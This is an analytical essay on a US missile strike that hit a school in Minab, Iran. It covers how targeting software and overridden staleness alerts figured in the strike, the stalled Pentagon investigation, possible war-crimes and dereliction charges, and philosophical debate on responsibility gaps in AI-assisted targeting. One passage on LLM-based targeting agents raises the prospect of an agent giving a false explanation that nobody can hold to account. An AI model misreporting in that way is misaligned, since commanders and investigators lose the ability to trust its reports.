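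Accounts of the strike disagree most about the role of AI. Albergotti's sources said in March that humans were to blame, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites on old lists. Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in more pictures and public records than people can. This is plausible, since Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings, but software finds a school only if somebody tells it to look for one. Saying in March that suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong" was also premature, because the formal investigation had barely begun.

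The investigation's report partly blames overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery, according to Crust News, which was relaying a Bloomberg story of 15 October. Crust News is an openly partisan site, and its one-line summary doesn't specify who relied on which system for what. Months earlier, Just Security had suggested that a tool such as Maven might have taken in the old DIA code and made it look like fresh analysis. Another possibility is that software let the staff assemble targets so fast that checking them all came to seem impractical. In that case, the software would have contributed to the deaths without making an error.

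### A correct warning that people overrode

If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly alerted the commanders to check the targets again, and they did not. This is the only known disagreement between the software and its users. Automation bias would have led the commanders to follow the alert.

Algorithm aversion doesn't explain the decision well either. According to the sources, the commanders were in a hurry and did not doubt that the data was old. An officer can fully believe a warning and still take the risk, particularly when other people will bear it. The experiments on trust in machine advice mostly measure whether people believe an adviser, so they offer little evidence about this kind of choice. Training officers to be more sceptical of software would not have saved the school and might have made the alert even easier to dismiss.

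The alert reportedly warned that information was old, not that the building was a school. Software can generate such a warning by comparing two dates, without AI. If nearly every target in Iran carried the same warning, commanders would have learned little from it about this one, and they may have got used to clicking past it. If only a few dozen targets carried it, ignoring it is much harder to defend. None of the published accounts gives the number of targets with the warning, and that number matters more for judging the commanders than whether the platform used AI.

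The same headquarters may have both ignored its software's warnings and relied too much on AI. Staff under pressure may welcome a program that supplies targets and resent one that slows them down, even when both are part of the same platform. The records of who saw the alert, who dismissed it and whether they gave a reason could settle much of this.

Some targeting experts hope to prevent a repeat with more software, according to The Decoder. A program could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. It would very likely have flagged the school. But commanders in a hurry could have bypassed this alert too, unless the system held the target back until somebody had checked it.

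### Where the investigation stands

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. By early July nobody had ordered it, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

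A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that the strike called for a probe by a general from outside Central Command, which was meant to replace the third stage. According to the official, the general submitted findings in April, but the military needed to examine the failures further because they went back years and involved several layers. Part of this is reasonable, since an agency whose own data may have caused the deaths should not be the main judge of them. But another of Cohen's sources said the two reviews could have run at the same time, and the need for further examination doesn't explain why Congress couldn't see the April version.

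In September, Bloomberg reported officials' accounts of a series of preventable failures behind the strike. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) repeats that story but adds no independent support, since Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster. A month later, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News carried the Bloomberg story, but they count as one source.

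The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report. Senators from both parties tried to force its release through the annual defence bill. According to WOKV, the Senate text would bar Hegseth from spending more than a quarter of his travel funds until he hands over this and other investigations. Cooper promised in May to make the findings public. Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

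### An intentional attack on civilians

Just Security argues that the most direct war crimes charge fails if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school, because the Rome Statute requires an intentional attack on civilians or civilian objects. It published this analysis before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. The new facts help a prosecutor somewhat, but probably not enough, because a commander can know that his information is old without knowing that a particular building is a school.

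The analyst doubted the target in 2019 and other people approved it later, so the analyst's note doesn't prove what they knew. A criminal court needs proof of what each defendant knew, and it can't combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's decision. If an approving officer had read the note, the case would be very different.

The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the US had "intentionally targeted a school building" and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident. This does not necessarily mean that the US knew the building was a school, since the American account also says the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The mission named the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack" that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian objects. It found reasonable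 grounds for this, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would use.

The mission presumably called the strike indiscriminate because attackers who don't find out what a building is have not really directed their attack at a military target. The term seems odd for a single precise missile, since it usually suggests rockets fired blindly into a town. The mission said the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The second phrase points towards recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted in the Galić case but which is hard to use under the ICC's general rule on intent. The State Department said the UN report was not credible. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, Shalev reports.

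Intent would be much easier to prove if somebody saw that the first missile had hit a school and could still have stopped the later ones. But missiles launched together would also arrive in quick succession, without anyone reassessing the strike between them. No public evidence shows which happened.

### A breach of precautions

By far the strongest case rests on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The target was fixed, the school was visible in commercial satellite images, and an ordinary internet search could have found it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had concluded by 12 March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

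CNN's account removes much of what was left of the commanders' defence. If they received an alert to verify the data again, they could not argue that they had no reason to suspect this entry among thousands, nor could they claim that they were unable to check if they chose speed instead. They could still argue that delay would have lost them the element of surprise or let missile crews escape. That might justify striking some targets on old information, but hardly a building on a base that would still have been there the next day.

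A breach of this kind makes the United States responsible as a state and could lead to compensation, as it eventually did after Iran Air 655. It does not by itself make any individual criminally liable. The US also interprets the law to protect attackers who had a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target was lawful. The bypassed warnings make that belief look less reasonable, though they don't show bad faith.

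### Command responsibility

Just Security considers a charge under Article 28 of the Rome Statute unlikely to succeed because, on its reading, a prosecutor would have to prove actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear warnings. That test applies to civilian superiors, so it might protect a defense secretary but not the officers at Central Command, who would face the lower "should have known" standard.

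Correcting the test makes the mental element easier to prove. A commander who knew that his staff were approving targets marked as out of date arguably should have known that some of those targets would be civilian. But the charge probably fails before the commander's knowledge matters, because command responsibility requires a crime by subordinates. If the analysts and missile crews honestly believed they were attacking a naval base, they committed no crime, even if the commander knew more than they did.

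The reports also suggest that senior commanders personally dismissed the warnings. If so, their liability would depend on their own decisions, and command responsibility would matter mainly for anyone above them who knew about the practice and let it continue. Withholding the report could also be relevant if a crime occurred, because commanders must punish crimes as well as prevent them. The United States is not a member of the ICC, so a trial there is very unlikely and the case is mostly a test of the doctrine.

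### Dereliction of duty

Just Security prefers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Under this article, a prosecutor has to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school.

When Just Security made this argument, the obvious failure was that nobody had updated the database, a failure many people had presumably shared over ten years. Some of them may have been civilians, whom Article 92 doesn't cover. CNN's report points to a later and more specific act, somebody's decision to proceed despite the warnings. That probably leaves fewer suspects, and the platform may have recorded their names.

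Such a case would depend on what the rules said about the alert. If they required staff to verify a flagged target again, bypassing the alert looks like dereliction. If they allowed a senior commander to waive the check, he could say that he had used his authority, and the prosecutor would have to show that he used it negligently. Rules of the second kind would put other schools at greater risk, because they would let a commander in a hurry waive the safeguard.

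A dereliction charge is the most realistic way to punish an individual, but a conviction might seem trivial compared with the deaths. The Haditha and Kunduz cases ended in light or purely disciplinary penalties, and a similar outcome is most likely here, if anything happens at all.

### The people and units involved

There appears to be no public information about how the strike has affected the analysts, the officers who approved it or the sailors who launched the missiles. Any claim that they have suffered moral injury, or that their units have become closer or more divided, would be a guess.

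The little evidence available concerns trust at higher levels. Investigators interviewed service members who were involved, but Central Command "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers read them, according to Cohen. People still choosing targets in the same war therefore couldn't learn from the mistake. Another official complained to Cohen that leaders were restricting even basic planning details, and said the only explanations would be that they feared disobedience or that "you don't trust us". This complaint is one anonymous person's view of relations between headquarters and the services, so it is weak evidence about cohesion in a targeting cell.

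In 2025 the DIA assessed that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted the president, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources connect that episode to the missing third stage at Minab. The episode may have left DIA analysts wondering whether anyone wants to hear their doubts about a target. Senator Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for raising such doubts and for reviewing a target afterwards. The answers would show whether the 2019 warning failed because of bad luck or because there was no channel for handling it.

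The analyst who gave that warning is in the situation closest to Shay's idea of betrayal by those in authority, but might equally feel only anger, or relief at having put it in writing. The sailors, by contrast, received coordinates they had no practical way to check, and within days the world knew what they had hit. Congress's planned study of drone personnel may cover some of the targeting staff, but probably not the missile crews.

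## Responsibility gaps and who gets the blame

The analysts, commanders and sailors involved in the Minab strike may all have believed they were attacking a naval base, in which case a court could find nobody guilty of killing the children. Someone could still deserve moral blame without being convicted, but some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is morally to blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

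### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that a machine that keeps learning does not fit the usual ways we assign blame for products. If a candle burns down a house, we blame the person who lit it, and if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

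Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and adds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Together, their argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system cannot control or foresee what it will do in a particular case.
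3. The system itself cannot deserve blame, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
4. So when the system does something terrible of its own accord, nobody deserves the blame.

Sparrow considers holding the commanding officer responsible, as armies do when artillery shells land off target. He objects that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer may suffer for choices the officer did not make. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act independently but are too young to bear full responsibility. In his view, using the weapons is unfair either to the victims or to the officer.

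The second step is the weakest, because people can often foresee how frequently a system will fail even if they can't foresee which cases it will get wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will work, but we would blame an officer who shelled a crowded street even though a gunner can't say where each shell will land. Developers can also stop an image classifier from learning before they issue it, and then test it, which makes it unlike the lift.

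### When a person approves each recommendation

Sparrow thought that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he noticed that a version of it returns when people rely on information that AI has already interpreted. A fighter pilot, for example, might see radar data only as icons marked friend or foe. A pilot who fires because an icon is wrong has still made the decision, but based it on a judgement that somebody or something else made.

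A human check on targeting software can be genuine without making the software pointless. Finding one rocket launcher in 10,000 satellite images might take an analyst weeks, but checking the image that the software has picked takes minutes. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects having an expert check each result because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available, but this reasoning doesn't hold for targeting.

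How much blame an approver deserves depends mainly on what she could check. If she approves a strike on a supposed barracks despite having a recent photograph of a playground there, there is no responsibility gap. An approver who has only the system's score for a man can still refuse, but she has no particular reason to refuse this target rather than the next one.

An operator also needs time to assess a decision before being held responsible for it. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a ship's gun that has to hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to keep it firing. The operator formally approves every shot but can't assess any of them. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative for the military to hold the operator liable for mistakes.

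*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time pressure that comes with the task from time pressure that superiors create. A nuclear missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and no commander can change that. In the reports from Gaza, by contrast, analysts hurried because their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues regard approval under either kind of pressure as a façade of control. But if superiors created the pressure, there is no responsibility gap, because much of the blame belongs to them.

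AI agents may make approval even less meaningful. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) discusses agents built on large language models. A commander could tell such an agent that one of several trucks probably holds a hostage and ask which one. The agent would decide which sensors to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when it had enough evidence. Davidovic argues that human judgement becomes ineffectual in the parts of the process where these agents work, and that some of their lethal uses can't be justified for the foreseeable future.

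Commanders have always relied on staff to decide which reports they see, so an agent that filters information doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. However, a commander can question an intelligence officer about what she left out, and blame her if she hid something. An agent might also produce an explanation, but nobody could hold it to account if the explanation were false. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with using agents this way.

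### Who could still deserve blame

A commander can deserve blame for choosing to use an unpredictable tool, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make this point about a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it kills civilians, provided the commander had enough knowledge and training. A general who has read the test results and uses the system in a crowded city meets that condition, but a brigade commander whose superiors supplied the software and said it worked may not.

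Several people can also each deserve part of the blame. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, a reply to Sparrow, that the military chain of command solves the problem by distributing responsibility. Suppose an official certifies a program without testing it in cities, a colonel lowers its threshold to get more targets, and an analyst doesn't check the photographs. Each has done something wrong and can be held responsible for it, even though none of them alone caused the resulting deaths.

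This reply is weaker when each person's fault is very small. If 50 people each fail to correct a database entry that looks like someone else's job, perhaps none of them deserves much blame, even if the result is dreadful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies created gaps like this long before AI. The outdated entry for the Minab school may be an example.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that somebody could agree in advance to take responsibility for an unpredictable machine, in exchange for the prestige of a high office, much as a captain answers for a ship. This would give someone senior a strong reason to demand good tests. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it, and victims' families might reasonably feel that the army had offered them a scapegoat who was rewarded for the role.

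Simpson and the philosopher Vincent Müller took a more relaxed view in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took proper care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of a weapon if its makers have reduced the risk as far as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves open the hardest question, which is what proper care means for AI, because people disagree about it. They also worry that engineers would end up deciding how much risk is acceptable. The cases also differ because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a target usually gain nothing from the attacker's software.

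### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four. The table applies their definitions to targeting.

| Gap | Example in targeting | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a wrong | Each person who handled a mistaken target has a good excuse | Giving at least one person the knowledge, time and authority to prevent the mistake |
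| Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to one another | An analyst can't tell a gun crew why a house was on the list | Training, and displays that show the evidence |
| Public accountability: officials can't explain their actions to the public | A ministry can't explain a strike because the supplier keeps its model secret | Officials who understand the system themselves, and contracts that let them disclose how it works |
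| Active responsibility: people don't recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm | An operator knows the law but gives in to pressure from superiors | Training, and protection for people who refuse |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A perfectly clear explanation given a month after a strike helps the public, but it comes too late to help the analyst prevent the strike. Conversely, a commander who knows that nobody can explain a system's advice can still deserve blame for using it where mistakes would kill people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore argue that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor always necessary.

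The gap in public accountability may have nothing to do with software. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon withheld a report.

### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson questions whether a well-informed officer could recognise bad advice, as the replies so far assume. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked expert commentators, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. One champion at first thought it was simply a bad move, but later commentary suggested that the move had won AlphaGo the game.

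Simpson expects military software to show the same "unpredictable brilliance". He imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town. Commanders would normally send infantry, because tanks are vulnerable to soldiers hiding in buildings. The system may have calculated that few enemy soldiers are nearby and that a tank could reach a crucial bridge before they dig in. The commander can't see that calculation, and the plan looks reckless to her given everything she has learned.

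If a commander rejects every plan from her decision-support software that looks reckless, she loses the software's main advantage. But Simpson argues that if she accepts one, she can rely only on the system's general record, and testing that record is mainly the job of the people who bought and approved the system. As long as she follows their guidance on when to use it, the blame for a bad result moves from her to them, or to the institution they work for. He extends this argument to unsurprising advice, and adds that the commander would no longer deserve praise for her victories.

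The argument identifies a real problem, but it goes too far. A commander deciding whether to trust surprising advice can look at the system's record on such advice, which is better evidence than its overall record. Suppose testers examine 1,000 recommendations and find that 98 percent of the 900 that officers would have expected are good, but only 40 percent of the 100 surprising ones are. The system is right 92 percent of the time overall, yet an officer who follows its surprising advice will be wrong in 60 percent of those cases. Testers could easily record this difference, and a commander who never asks for it deserves some blame.

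Go is also a poor model for war. AlphaGo's successor learned by playing itself 4.9 million times under fixed rules, with a clear winner each time. CSET warns that the scarcity of combat data limits how well software can predict the outcome of combat. Simpson himself notes that enemies adapt and that training can't fully reproduce them.

Simpson's argument also applies much better to tactics than to identifying targets. A strange plan may turn out to be brilliant, but whether a building is a school or a barracks is a question of fact. An analyst who sees children in the yard has excellent grounds for overruling the software. A score based on phone records is closer to his case, because the analyst may not understand the pattern behind it even if it is correct. The law still requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, whoever approved the software.

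Surprising plans could also strain vertical cohesion. Simpson observes that they usually put some soldiers at greater risk than an ordinary plan would. The tank crew in his example would know that their orders contradicted their training, and their commander couldn't tell them why. He thinks patients are entitled to insist on an explanation from their doctor, even if it means worse treatment, but that soldiers gave up this choice when they enlisted. That may mean they have to obey, but they could still lose trust in a commander who can only say that the system recommended the plan, especially if some of them die.

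### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person who had little control over a complex automated system can be blamed when it fails. She takes the name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

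Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the misleading control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. These failures got much less attention in the early coverage. Elish chose notorious accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators take the blame for other people's failures.

An analyst in a targeting cell could become a crumple zone. If she approved a mistaken target, she is easy to identify, while the decision to lower the threshold may have been made in a meeting weeks earlier. She is also usually junior, and her superiors may decide who investigates. A commander can also blame the software, a risk that Hay described for the Modern War Institute. Neither the analyst nor the commander would then have much reason to change anything.

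### How the public and soldiers assign blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, tested how Americans assign blame when a drone strike kills civilians by mistake. In three survey experiments with a representative sample, they varied how much the machine did by itself. The more autonomous the machine was, the less respondents blamed its military operator. Respondents also trusted the operator less as a person, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

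Operators get less blame when the machine has more autonomy. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people consider how much control an operator had and don't treat operators purely as crumple zones. However, the reduced blame can still be too much, since an operator who had no control should presumably get none.

The survey result is less reassuring for users of decision-support AI. Because a person approves every strike, the public may see such a system as closer to human control than to machine autonomy, and blame the approver. The public may not know that she had 20 seconds to decide and a quota to meet. The survey also doesn't show how armies assign blame, since the people who decide on promotions and punishments know more about the unit than the public does and may have their own conduct to defend.

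Soldiers' views of blame matter more for cohesion than the public's. Lushenko surveyed American officers and cadets about their trust in AI, but he did not ask whom they would blame after a mistake. A study could give soldiers accounts of a mistaken strike that differ only in whether software or a colleague recommended the target, how long the analyst had to check it, and whether the army punished the analyst, the commander or nobody. The soldiers would say who deserved blame and rate how willing they would be to serve under that commander. Those ratings would show whether unfair blame damages trust in leaders, and by how much.

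### What unfair blame does to a unit

An analyst who takes the blame for her commander's quota has suffered the kind of betrayal by authority that Shay regards as the source of moral injury. Her colleagues will notice, and they might grow closer as they unite against the commander, while the vertical bond they rely on to pass warnings upwards weakens. These effects are inferred, but the resentment among Australian troops whose commanders refused to accept responsibility gives the inference some support.

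Unfair blame can also make future mistakes more likely. Amoroso and colleagues, like Hay, think that wrongly overruling a system is riskier for a person's career than wrongly following it. Suppose an analyst expects to get into trouble half the time when she wrongly rejects a target, but only a tenth of the time when she wrongly approves one. If she cares only about her career, she should approve any target unless she is more than 83 percent sure it is wrong.

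Even if the two risks were equal, she would still approve a target she thought had a 49 percent chance of being a family home. She would reject targets whenever her doubt exceeded 10 percent only if a wrong approval were nine times as risky for her as a wrong rejection. Most analysts presumably care about more than their careers, so these invented figures exaggerate the effect. Still, an army that wants careful analysts should make it very safe to reject a target. Punishing wrong approvals more harshly would also correct the incentive, but it would put even more of the blame on junior staff.

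### What the proposed remedies would fix

Most proposals deal with one part of the problem, and several could create new crumple zones.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum decision time | Approvals too fast for any thought | Approvers who have nothing to check |
| Named approvers | Doubt about who made a decision | Unfair blame, if only junior staff are named |
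| Decision logs | Disputes about what the approver saw and how long she had | Bad decisions made outside the software |
| Incident reporting | Mistakes that other units repeat | The question of who deserves blame |
| Responsible AI officer | Warnings that have nowhere to go | Commanders who ignore the warnings |
| Tests by commanders | The excuse that nobody knew the error rate | Particular mistakes that no test would predict |

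*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI policy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defensive systems. The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, and it would be far too weak as a standard for decision support. Five seconds might stop somebody from clicking by reflex, but it isn't enough time to discover that a building is a school. The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets would easily meet that standard.

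Recording who approved each target takes little effort and would make it harder for a whole headquarters to blame the software. But if the record names only the analyst, investigators will start with her and may stop there. The record should also name whoever set the threshold, the quota and the time allowed, and whoever certified the program for that use. Amoroso and colleagues similarly want armies to define responsibilities at the design, deployment and operational stages.

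Decision logs help investigators distinguish a careless analyst from one who could not have avoided the error. To do this, the logs need to record what she saw on the screen, including any warnings and the age of the data. A log that records only her click would make her look responsible for things she couldn't have known.

CSET recommends that units document both software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. Such reports could prevent more deaths than a fair trial would, though they wouldn't settle who deserves blame. They should include wrong targets that somebody caught in time. If one cell stops 30 mistaken strikes on clinics in a month, other cells using the same model need to know, even though nobody has died and there is nobody to punish.

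CSET would give this documentation to a responsible AI officer in each unit, who would also teach colleagues about the software and report incidents to a higher authority. The analyst who doubted the Minab target could have taken her warning to such an officer, though this would have helped only if the officer could get it into the database. But an officer whose career depends on the unit's commander will hesitate to report that commander's quota. Everybody else may also treat AI mistakes as the officer's problem. An officer with the power to suspend a tool could fairly share the blame for leaving it on, but one who can only write reports would be easy to scapegoat.

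Duties to test best answer Matthias's original argument, because testing gives people the foresight they would otherwise be excused for lacking. CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a system, operators in lethal work to pass examinations, and units to renew their certification regularly. Simpson is right that a field commander can't repeat the work of a national testing agency, but she can still check whether the tool works in the city where she is about to use it.

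If a commander's staff carefully check 100 recommendations in a local test and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be around 3 percent, which would mean about 30 wrong targets in the next 1,000 recommendations. She should tell the analysts and her own superiors that figure before the first strike. The analysts would then know how much checking their work needed, and she could not later blame the mistakes on them alone.
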